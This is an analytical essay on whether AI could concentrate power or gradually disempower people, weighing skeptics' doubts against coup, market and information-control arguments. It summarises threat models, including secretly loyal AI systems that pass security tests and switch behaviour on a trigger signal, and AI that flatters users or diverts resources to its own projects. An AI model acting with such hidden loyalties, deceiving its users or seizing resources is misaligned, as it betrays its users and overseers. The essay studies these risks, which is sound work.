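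It is less clear how much power AI adds. Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that governments can censor in other ways, such as by banning foreign models, as China already does. They also acknowledge that courts and constitutions restrain governments in liberal democracies, though in the United States the right to free speech might protect a private owner who slants a model. An owner who does this too obviously will lose customers if people can easily switch to another model. Control of information is therefore most dangerous where a state bans other models or few companies offer them.

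### Controlling markets and infrastructure

A product only has to be cheap and good enough to make customers dependent on its supplier. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China cited the example of Huawei. A congressional committee warned in 2012 that the Chinese company's equipment threatened American networks, but small rural telephone carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove and replace such equipment.

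An AI supplier could gain a hold over its customers even if its models have no goals, just as a supplier of radios for telephone masts can. The argument that this could concentrate power depends on four premises: customers find AI worth using, few companies can supply it, something makes it hard for customers to leave, and suppliers turn that dependence into wider power, for example by dictating terms to governments. Doubts about AI's abilities remove the first premise only if AI is so disappointing that customers give up on it.

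The largest companies are betting heavily that customers won't. Amazon plans capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, up to $88 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total at up to $828 billion, not far below US defense spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier.

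Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also committed to spending far into the future. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's tally of these commitments, which includes 30-year leases and some items unrelated to data centers. Few newcomers could raise sums of this kind, so the spending supports the premise that only a few companies can supply AI at the largest scale.

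The spending is weaker evidence that these companies will have power over anyone, because it reflects what they hope to sell. In the third quarter of 2026, four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count, all except Microsoft, spent more than their operations brought in. Stanciuc cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that much of the investment may never pay off. If AI turns out to be much less useful than the companies expect, they will own data centers that too few people want, and doubts about AI's abilities will have been a good reason to worry less about the companies' power.

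If AI disappoints, everyone else's dependence on these companies would be no less worrying. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that trouble at these companies would spread to the rest of the market, because they make up so much of it and are borrowing more. A skeptic who expects AI to disappoint should think this harm more likely than an enthusiast does.

Companies can also gain power through the information that models use. Suppose a newspaper spends months investigating a city's water supply. Once it publishes, others can copy the findings for almost nothing, and competition pushes the price towards zero. AI makes such findings easier to extract and combine. Companies with enough capital to exploit them gain the most, and the newspaper has less reason to pay for another investigation. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information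 Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, see no natural limit to this process and think that, at the extreme, it could concentrate financial, informational and market power in very few actors, or even one.

The evidence from news readers looks less bleak so far. In 27 markets that the Reuters Institute surveyed, 4% of people said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, against 19% for search engines. But only 9% of people in those markets used chatbots for news, so nearly half of those users said they regularly clicked through. Slow adoption gives newspapers some protection for now, though people may misremember what they click on, and the numbers could worsen as more people use chatbots.

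### Open models and who controls them

Some of the best evidence against concentration comes from Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, who are worried about a different problem. They spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese AI and found that businesses from startups to the Fortune 500 are adopting Chinese open-weight models because these are cheap, easy to customize and competitive with leading American systems.

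The details in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) do not look like monopoly. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer for these models, and a business that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer changes the terms for later versions. Such use doesn't show up in sales figures. It would also be missing from the count that gave three American companies 88% of business use, because that count covered only use through programming interfaces.

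The chairmen see a new dependence, this time on China. They say that Chinese developers are taking heavy losses with state support, that new licenses require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery says that companies will ignore security for a lower price, and that China knows this.

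DoorDash's answers to the investigators only partly support the chairmen. The company could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but estimated that one, which it had built into a larger system, would take six months to replace. That would be expensive and inconvenient, but a supplier has limited power over a company that can leave within six months. Leaving might be much harder for a hospital or power company than for a food-delivery service, and the committees examined only three companies in detail.

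Open models also don't change who owns the computers. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on infrastructure belonging to service providers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Anyone who downloads a model still has to buy or rent chips to run it, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most of the world's AI computing. Vincent and colleagues argue that open models may fail to spread power if the best closed models keep their lead, or if only people with capital can profit from the open ones. So the adoption of Chinese models weakens the premise that few companies can supply a good model, but not the premise that few can supply the computing.

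If the doubters are right that AI will be adopted slowly, customers will take longer to become dependent on it, and competitors and regulators will have more time to respond. But AI companies would also wait longer for revenue. The richest could outlast the others, and slow adoption might then leave fewer suppliers by the time most people needed one.

### Seizing a state

In August 1991 a group of Soviet hard-liners tried to take power and sent tanks into Moscow. The attempt collapsed within days, partly because KGB commandos would not storm the Russian parliament building. Most people who want to overthrow a government need soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and some of them may refuse.

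Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organization Forethought, argue that AI could remove this obstacle. They identify three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, where a head of state or a general could replace people with AI systems that obey only him, and so no longer need human support. The second is secret loyalty. For example, developers could build a military robot that passes the army's security tests but later obeys the developers instead. The third is exclusive access, where a few people in an AI company or a government have AI with superhuman skill in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and nobody else has comparable AI.

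The AI doesn't need goals of its own in any of these cases. In fact, the plotters want to be rid of soldiers who have their own goals. Even with secret loyalty, the developers are the ones scheming. They could train a robot to change its behavior when it receives a particular signal. The robot would then act against its users' wishes but do what the developers wanted, so it would not be a dangerous agent as defined here.

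Someone who becomes convinced that AI has no will of its own therefore has no reason to worry less about these coups, and may have reason to worry slightly more. A general who thought AI might have its own plans would hesitate to give it control of the army, because it could take the country from him after the coup succeeded. If AI has no plans of its own, that can't happen, and he no longer has this reason to hesitate.

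The claim that AI cannot plan would be a reason to doubt that these coups could happen, since a system that can't plan can't run a ministry or a military campaign, however obedient it is. But in this context, the claim is a doubt about AI's ability.

These doubts have force because Davidson and colleagues assume AI that matches or surpasses human experts. The 2026 evidence on reliability favors the skeptics. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, even the best models were less dependable over repeated attempts and were weakest at interpreting pictures. Plotters usually get one attempt, and they would need machines that could cope with a crowd, a mutiny or a blocked road unlike anything in the machines' training. Replacing soldiers also takes large numbers of working robots, which progress on text alone will not supply.

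The evidence on hacking favors Davidson and colleagues, because AI is already formidable in this field, which plotters would care about. The House chairmen cite a September 2026 finding by an American AI developer that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could, without human help, build complete exploits, which are programs that attack a computer through a flaw in its software. It did this about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

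But the same finding also weakens the concern about exclusive access. If an open model can match a restricted one within five months, the people with the restricted one have only that long to use their advantage. How much this lowers the risk depends on how quickly they could turn a lead in hacking into control of a state, and on whether defenders use the models available to them.

AI could also make a coup easier without replacing everyone. Suppose plotters need the cooperation of 1,000 people, and AI can reliably do the work of 900. They now have to win over only 100, whom they can choose carefully and pay well. This would help them less if the remaining 100 included every armed soldier, as they might while robots work poorly. Still, if a skeptic shows that AI falls short of expert level, that only means plotters will need some human help.

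Slow adoption would hold back the loyal army, because governments take years to buy weapons, and legislators, courts and rival officers could object along the way. Slow adoption would do less to hold back plotters inside an AI company, who could use their own models without waiting for a buyer. If everyone else is slow to adopt AI, these insiders gain a larger advantage over the people who would have to stop them.

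### Whether the concentration would last

Even if one of these arguments succeeds, the result would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Standard Oil once refined about 90% of America's oil, but the Supreme Court ordered its breakup in 1911. In their October 2026 analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step towards a permanent outcome needs its own evidence. One has to explain why recovery would remain out of reach, not just show that the harm is severe or that people have failed to recover by some date.

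They express this with a conditional probability. Let F be a harmful process, such as a few companies gaining control of the economy, and let Q be the probability that people keep or regain meaningful influence if F happens. Then

P(F and permanent loss of influence) = P(F) × (1 − Q)

If P(F) is 0.3 and Q is 0.9, the result is 0.03. If Q is only 0.5, the result is 0.15. These numbers are invented, but they show why $828 billion of spending is not enough to conclude that humanity is in danger. The spending might justify a higher P(F), but it is almost no evidence about Q.

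Anyone answering the objection has to explain why the usual remedies would fail. Someone worried about censorship must explain why people could never get information from abroad, from one another or from a later, more liberal government. Someone worried about monopoly must explain why rivals could not enter and why states could not break up or take over the dominant companies. DoorDash's quick exit is evidence against permanent monopoly, at least for models. Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration includes a similar requirement.

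A lack of goals in AI systems reassures people about rogue AI, but it would make a dictatorship that relied on those systems more stable. Dictators often fall because soldiers and officials desert them, and AI that served only the dictator would not desert. The regime might also survive his death if the AI then obeyed a chosen successor.

Doubts about ability are relevant again, though, because the regime would have to keep working for generations. A model with fixed weights becomes outdated as the world changes, so somebody has to train it further or replace it. If that takes human engineers, they could refuse, as the commandos did in 1991. A lack of continual learning could therefore keep the regime from lasting forever, even though it might not prevent a coup.

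A temporary dictatorship would still be unacceptable. A regime that falls after forty years can ruin the lives of everyone who lived under it, so someone can reasonably oppose concentrated power without believing it would be permanent.

The effect of each doubt on the three routes is as follows.

| Route | What AI must do | Doubt about agency | Doubt about ability | Doubt about speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
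| Controlling what people see | Write persuasively, filter and rank content | No effect | Little effect | Delays the influence of chatbots, but comes too late for social media |
| Controlling markets and infrastructure | Be good enough for the price | No effect | Lowers the risk if customers give up on AI | Gives rivals and regulators more time, but may favor the richest suppliers |
| Seizing a state | Replace many experts, officials and soldiers | No effect, or raises the risk slightly | Lowers the risk most | Delays loyal armies more than plotters inside an AI company |

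## Checking the doubts against gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of people's influence to AI. Unlike a coup, it could happen even if nobody wanted it, so there may be no plotters to stop. Jan Kulveit, who helped develop the idea, argues in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that, to the extent that our institutions serve us, they do so mostly because we are "extremely useful" to them. Once they no longer need human thinking, he argues, we should expect them to serve us less well.

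A state, for example, has selfish reasons to keep its citizens healthy and educated, because they earn the wages it taxes and staff its offices and army. If AI did all that work, the citizens could still vote, but the government would lose these reasons to look after them.

### The argument in seven premises

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims. One combines what AI can do with how competition leads institutions to use it. Splitting that claim in two gives seven premises, which depend on different things being true of AI.

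| Premise | What it needs |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well | None of the three |
| 2. They do so partly because they need people's work and thinking | None of the three |
| 3. AI becomes able to do most of that work | Ability |
| 4. Competition leads institutions to use AI in people's place | Ability, and speed for the date |
| 5. Institutions that need people less serve them less, as votes, wages and consumer choice lose force | None of the three |
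| 6. Losses in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse | None of the three |
| 7. People cannot get their influence back | Ability, and speed in part |

If all seven are true, people permanently lose control of their own institutions.

80,000 Hours describes how gradual disempowerment might happen. A financial firm buys AI systems that trade better than people do, and makes so much money that its competitors buy them too. Politicians who take advice from AI win elections. At first, everyone who adopts the systems gains. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. Government officials discover that they don't understand the systems running public services well enough to change them. Throughout, the systems pursue measures of success that don't quite match what is good for people.

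Someone whose work nobody needs gains nothing by threatening to stop working. Without a wage she also has less to spend, so companies have less reason to care what she wants to buy. She can still vote for a minister who promises to help, but the minister depends on systems that no official can redirect.

Culture changes for a similar reason. A community that taught its members to stop working or to harm themselves would shrink or collapse, so such ideas have rarely lasted. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a forum post by a sympathetic critic, credits Kulveit and colleagues with noticing that this check works only while communities depend on their members' labor. If AI keeps a community rich whatever its members believe, ideas that harm them can survive much longer.

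Each of these losses can worsen the others. A media company with addictive AI-made programs can shift what voters want, and a government that pays less attention to voters is less likely to regulate the media company.

### Obedient AI and the people who own it

None of the premises requires an AI system with goals of its own. The trading system in the example does what the firm bought it to do. Someone who is convinced that AI has no drives can therefore still accept the whole argument.

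A skeptic might go further and say that AI will reliably do what its owners want and tell them the truth. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that this changes who loses. People would no longer earn wages, but those who own AI companies and other capital would receive the income from AI. If AI systems somehow earned money for themselves, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the revenue to people. The paper also questions how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would lose their power, since truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger and the group is small enough to reach an agreement.

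The critic concludes that obedient AI would probably concentrate power, and that a world in which obedient AI disempowers everyone is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Power could concentrate without a coup if owners let competition continue while everyone else became less and less necessary.

Owning most of the wealth is not always enough to keep power. Before the Industrial Revolution, English landowners dominated Parliament. They kept most of their land, but industry created new fortunes that went largely to others, and the landowners eventually lost control of the country to other people. By contrast, if the owners of AI lost power and no other human gained it, the resources would have to go to something of no value to anyone.

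The critic tries to build such a case. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs, and customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. People come to accept AI systems spending part of the economy's resources on their own projects. Those who disagree use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the wealth shrinks. The critic found this story more convincing than expected. But it assumes that AI systems have their own preferences, even if they never scheme, and a skeptic about agency can reject that assumption.

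The doubt about agency therefore makes it less likely that everyone loses influence, and more likely that a few owners keep theirs. It doesn't reduce the risk for people who live on their wages and own no shares in an AI company.

Handing decisions to AI might also be good for people. The critic considers human decision-makers selfish and often incompetent, and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to AI systems that were wiser and shared our interests. 80,000 Hours agrees that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent management. But it worries that people will give up control without meaning to, in a way few would endorse.

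### Whether being needed protects people

The argument could also fail for reasons that have little to do with AI. A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* asked why modern economies support so many people who don't work, if institutions look after people because those people are useful. Another replied that workers care about their relatives, so a state that needs workers also has to look after their parents and children. This explains pensions without giving up the premise, but it also implies that pensioners would lose their protection once workers lost theirs.

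Norway is a harder case for Kulveit and colleagues. Its government gets a large income from oil, which needs few workers, and still treats its citizens well. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the government's dependence on citizens that helped create them. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so nobody knows whether the institutions would survive if they didn't.

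A commenter on the same post gives Belarus as an example of what happens to people without bargaining power. Its rulers ignored large protests after Alexander Lukashenko's disputed election victory. But Belarus needs its workers about as much as other countries do, so the example suggests that being needed is not enough to make rulers listen.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, another forum essay, disputes the premise that institutions serve people fairly well today. It cites a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page of 1,779 US policy issues between 1981 and 2002. When a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organized interests, the majority generally lost. According to the essay, people would therefore begin from a weaker position than Kulveit and colleagues assume, and would find it harder to resist disempowerment.

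The same finding also counts against the argument. American employers and the government needed workers throughout those years. If most citizens had little say over policy even then, they have less political influence to lose when AI makes them unnecessary. A defender could reply that being needed brought Americans other benefits, such as wages and schools. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of people's present well-being depends on their usefulness.

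### Full, partial and sector-by-sector replacement

Suppose a country has a national income of $1,000 billion and taxes all income at 30%. The table shows what might happen to its finances if AI replaced some or nearly all of its workers. The figures are invented, and all amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Today | Partial replacement | Full replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National income | 1,000 | 1,300 | 2,000 |
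| Wages | 600 | 520 | 100 |
| Profits of ten AI companies | 50 | 390 | 1,500 |
| Other profits | 350 | 390 | 400 |
| Tax revenue | 300 | 390 | 600 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Share of revenue from the ten companies | 5% | 30% | 75% |

Today, a general strike would cost this state 60% of its revenue while it lasted, and the state would soon lose most of the rest because companies can't make profits without workers. After full replacement, the state could lose all the tax it collects on wages and still have $570 billion, nearly twice its present revenue. The finance minister would then have much more to fear from ten companies threatening to move abroad than from a strike.

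The state would also have enough money to make every citizen better off than today. Voters could demand that it do so, but they could no longer back up the demand by refusing to work.

Partial replacement is very different from full replacement, because the remaining workers may be able to shut down the whole operation. If AI does 90% of the work at a power station but can't deal with unfamiliar faults, the technicians who can have as much leverage as the whole staff once had. If AI stays as unreliable as Marcus expects, many workplaces will have workers like these, and institutions will still have to keep them content. This is the best reason to think that doubts about AI's ability count against gradual disempowerment.

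The need for competent staff protects fewer people than it might seem to. If a station that employed 500 people now needs only 50, the other 450 have lost their leverage. Some institutions can also manage without competent staff. A government benefits office could let an unreliable system reject valid claims, because the claimants have no other office to go to.

People are still involved in the companies researchers have studied so far. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) cites an MIT study of more than 20 companies that found employees moving into supervisory roles. These employees may have gained influence if they understand the work and can overrule the AI, but they have lost it if they approve results they can't judge. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly argues that even if all programmers used AI to write all their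 code, this would not show that they had lost power, and that researchers might have to interview them to find out.

A lack of continual learning in AI agents would protect workers who are valued for knowing a particular workplace, such as a nurse who has learned over years which doctors to call and which patients hide their pain. But employers can reorganize work to require less local knowledge, as supermarkets did when they installed self-checkout machines. They can also keep a few experienced people to write instructions for the AI.

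AI may take over one sector after another, probably starting with office work, since robots still lag behind. A state that replaced its clerks with AI but still needed human nurses, builders and soldiers would depend on a large part of its population. However, displaced clerks would compete for the remaining jobs and push down wages there. Resistance might also be harder to organize. If translators lose their jobs three years before bookkeepers, neither group is large enough to win a strike by itself, although the bookkeepers would have three years' warning.

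If AI never gets beyond partial replacement, the argument no longer supports its conclusion that people in general permanently lose their influence. It still supports the smaller claim that many people lose bargaining power while others keep it.

### When AI might be able to do most work

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. In April and May 2026 it asked them when a commercially available AI system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. To qualify, the system would have to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

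In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

These dates leave out the 20% chance that AI doesn't reach this level this century. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 80% to include it gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A skeptic about ability can fairly say that typical experts think AI will more likely than not fall short of this level in 2050, but they also think it will probably get there within the lifetime of today's children.

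The survey's milestone is stricter than the argument requires in some ways and looser in others. An employer can replace an average bookkeeper with an average AI system, and institutions could stop needing most people while AI still failed in a few occupations. But the milestone leaves out physical work, and few employers would replace a worker with a system that cost five times as much. It also concerns when such a system exists, which may be long before most institutions use it.

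Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would first solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

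This evidence does not justify moving the 2050 date forward by decades. AI has improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where developers can check the answers. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd confirms they were right. At the end of 2025, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected, but assisting with a task is much less than replacing the person who does it.

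Forecasters also revise their dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* notes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two researchers at AI Futures, moved their dates for artificial general intelligence later in 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Still, the panel answered before AI's successes in mathematics that autumn, and its members would probably give earlier dates today.

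### How people might push back

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In his August 2026 critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back, so that society slides towards disaster while people look on. He considers this unlikely because disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organized resistance.

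Resistance starts with how people interpret events. If a bank's customers believe it is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Predictions can also defeat themselves. If enough people come to believe that AI will take away their influence, they may act to keep it.

English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers rioted against threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects workers threatened by AI to organize better, because many of them are highly skilled. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. He also draws on reactance theory in psychology, which holds that people try to regain a freedom they feel someone is taking away. An AI system that supervises a person's life too closely could provoke this reaction, although others may grow attached to such systems and defend them.

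Countries will also react differently. The European Union has stronger traditions of protecting workers and regulating markets than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls both the economy and AI. Jedlička therefore doubts that AI will spread evenly enough to disempower people everywhere. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when people react strongly enough to redirect AI's development, possibly before the technology they fear exists.

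These objections challenge the premises that competition will lead institutions to replace people and that people could never recover. They don't depend on any doubt about AI.

Defenders of the argument can reply that resistance works only if the people resisting are needed. The screenwriters' strike put pressure on studios because the studios needed scripts. If a studio could get equally good scripts from AI, it could wait until the writers gave up. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine breakers' direct impact was also often short-lived. People would have to resist while employers and governments still depended on them.

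A further reply is Kulveit's complaint about "shell games", which one commenter on *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* explains as specialists in one part of society assuming that another part will solve the problem. An economist may expect the state to redistribute the profits from AI, and a political scientist may expect voters to make the state do it. But those voters may get their opinions from AI-made media funded by the same profits. A remedy in one part of society doesn't help if AI has weakened people's position there too.

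The usual reply to the point about differences between countries is that a country that restricts AI could fall behind richer and better-armed rivals until competition forced it to follow them. It is unclear how strong this pressure would be. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests that it would be manageable, because only a few states and companies lead in AI and they will deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

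Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. Societies have often corrected their course, but he warns that they may be less lucky with machines cleverer than people. He also concedes that gradual disempowerment could proceed for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it.

His critique gives good reason to doubt that people will lose their influence smoothly, everywhere and forever, but less reason to doubt that they could lose it in some countries for a very long time. The critique is stronger if AI stays unreliable, because people then keep the leverage that makes resistance work.

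### What slow adoption would change

In the argument for gradual disempowerment, slower AI progress delays the outcome, but a low enough limit on what AI can do prevents it. Suppose that institutions stop depending on people once AI does 80% of paid work, and that AI could eventually do 90%. If AI takes over 4 percentage points of the work each year, it reaches 80% after 20 years. At 2 points a year, it takes 40 years. If AI can never do more than 60% of the work, institutions continue to depend on people however fast it progresses.

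Twenty extra years could still make a great difference. While its workers can still strike, a country could give every citizen shares in its AI companies or a constitutional right to part of their profits. Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that systemic risks like this one are existential, place much of their hope in such chances to adapt. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* even favors leaving most of the work until later, because a gradual problem becomes easier to understand as it develops and people could use AI to help solve it, whereas a coup may be impossible to stop by the time people notice it.

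In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo gives a reason not to wait. He argues that many proposed safeguards, such as procedures for challenging an AI system's decisions, assume that people will still be able to use them. An official who has not assessed a benefit claim herself for ten years may be unable to tell what is wrong with the AI's assessment. In his model, people's capacity to govern declines past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years if nobody acts. Standard safeguards only delay this to 25 to 35 years.

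The reliability of a model like this depends on its assumption that people's abilities decline as they delegate more. But about 58% of the experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. The public was divided, with 37% expecting people to get better and 39% expecting them to get worse. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* points out that the share of American adults in the lowest group for literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Chatbots had hardly spread by then, so they can't explain much of the rise, but it shows that a population's abilities can decline within a few years.

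Slow adoption gives people a good chance of avoiding disempowerment if they keep their abilities. If they lose those abilities, a slow decline could even be more dangerous than a fast one, because no single year would be bad enough to make them act. A skeptic who relies on slow adoption therefore has to say what people will do with the extra time while employers and governments still need them.

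## Skeptics who treat concentrated power as the greater danger

Many of the best-known people who doubt that AI will turn against its makers have also warned about the companies and governments that own it. Some worry about what owners do or might do with AI, while others think it would shift power even if every owner behaved well. Their doubts also differ, and hardly any of them describe the danger as existential.

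### Control of information

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, publicly criticized Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three prominent researchers who had warned about AI. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he called their doomsday scenarios "preposterous" and said their fear-mongering helped corporate lobbyists. He accused the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of using safety as a pretext to win rules that favored their own companies. His own fear, which he wrote kept him up at night, was that restrictions on open-source AI would lead to a handful of American and Chinese companies taking control of AI platforms, endangering democracy and cultural diversity.

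His employer, Meta, stood to benefit from this argument because it was releasing its Llama models for anyone to download. The Decoder thought he was sincere, since a researcher of his standing could work wherever he liked. His later statements support that. In January 2026, after leaving Meta, he told a group of British parliamentarians that the biggest risk he saw was "capture of information by a small number of companies through proprietary systems", according to CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026). He also admitted that Meta had lost ground as a provider of open systems.

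LeCun told the parliamentarians that people will need many different AI assistants for the same reason they need many different news media. The comparison suggests that he would object even to a well-meaning monopolist. If a country has only one newspaper, nobody else will print the stories that even an honest editor misses or misjudges.

His doubts about language models don't weaken this warning. He said people overrate the models' intelligence because the models are good at language. But an assistant that is good at language can already influence what people believe, and people who overrate its intelligence may trust it too much. A better reason to worry less is that few people get their news from chatbots so far.

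In 2023 LeCun also complained that people who want to regulate AI research treat its developers as incompetent, reckless or evil, when he thinks they are capable of doing the right things. This trust is compatible with his worry about a few developers dominating AI if he trusts them to build a safe product but doesn't trust any small group to decide what everyone reads.

American companies' enthusiasm for Chinese open-weight models would probably only partly please him. It reduces the power of a few American suppliers, but he told the parliamentarians that neither the United States nor China should dominate AI. He said that democracy and cultural diversity were at stake, but did not suggest that humanity might never recover from such dominance.

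### AI as an amplifier

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rank the dangers in much the same order but start from a different doubt. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that capability automatically brings power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. An AI system might understand finance better than any banker and still have no power over a bank until the bank lets it move money. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI from gaining power, while people who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will gain it somehow, and so concentrate on giving the system harmless goals.

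"Power is not just a property of the AI system itself," Narayanan said on a podcast quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025). He said power also depends on the environment in which people deploy the system, which "we control". A later interview with him, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), takes its title from the same distinction.

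For anyone worried about concentrated power, it matters a lot who "we" are. If a bank's directors decide what its AI may do, they control the environment, and the clerks and customers don't. Narayanan gives a good reason not to fear the AI, but the same reasoning is grounds for paying attention to the directors.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that further research may show there was never any risk. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Unless someone deflected it, the asteroid would either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. By contrast, no amount of measurement would show that the risk of nuclear war had been zero all along. Narayanan and Kapoor think misalignment may pose no catastrophic risk partly because organizations test a system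 on small matters before trusting it with large ones. If a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put such a system in charge of something important.

Earlier technologies have already caused many of the social dangers, so these are not speculative in this sense. The Industrial Revolution brought rapid urbanization, harsh working conditions and exploitation, and socialism arose partly in response. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor list harms including mass surveillance, large job losses in some occupations, the decline of the free press and concentration of power. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these harms matter far more than the catastrophic risks. The harms come from people and organizations pursuing their own interests, with AI as an "amplifier of existing instabilities in our society".

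Some of the dangers fit the word "amplifier" better than others. A police force that already watches dissidents can use AI to watch more of them. But gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, does more than amplify an existing conflict, because AI removes one of the reasons powerful institutions have had to look after people.

The word "misuse" is also slightly misleading, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't blame only bad users. In their essay, they treat misuse as a separate category, with examples such as a criminal who uses AI to write fraudulent emails. An employer who lawfully uses AI to push down wages is not misusing it in that sense. They say that Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating risks still relies largely on threats such as cyberattackers, whereas their own concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism".

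Narayanan and Kapoor also take competitive pressure seriously. American steamboat companies and meatpackers once competed by neglecting safety. Being careful raised their costs and gained them little, because customers could not judge safety and the companies did not bear the full cost of accidents. Once regulators made companies bear those costs, the pressure to neglect safety went away. Narayanan and Kapoor see self-driving cars as an encouraging recent case. Waymo was the most careful of four leading companies and had the best safety record, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise was heading for closure.

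Social media went less well. TikTok pressured its rivals to rely more on recommendation software, regulators were slow to act, and researchers still dispute how much harm the feeds do. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the contrast partly to how easily people can trace a harm to a product. A car crash is easy to see and immediately hurts the manufacturer's reputation.

Losing influence is more like the harm from social media. A citizen whose representative stops listening to her can rarely tell which product is responsible, so no company is likely to lose business or be penalized by a regulator for it. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is therefore less reassuring about power than about accidents. If one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, an accident might destroy data on a catastrophic scale, but they write that such concentration would be a bigger problem than the accident.

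They are more confident that AI will not become meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political opinions do not refute this, because participants lose nothing by changing an opinion. But a government that wants its citizens to stay ignorant of a massacre doesn't have to persuade them to make a sacrifice. And a chatbot that argues no better than a trained canvasser can talk to millions of people at once.

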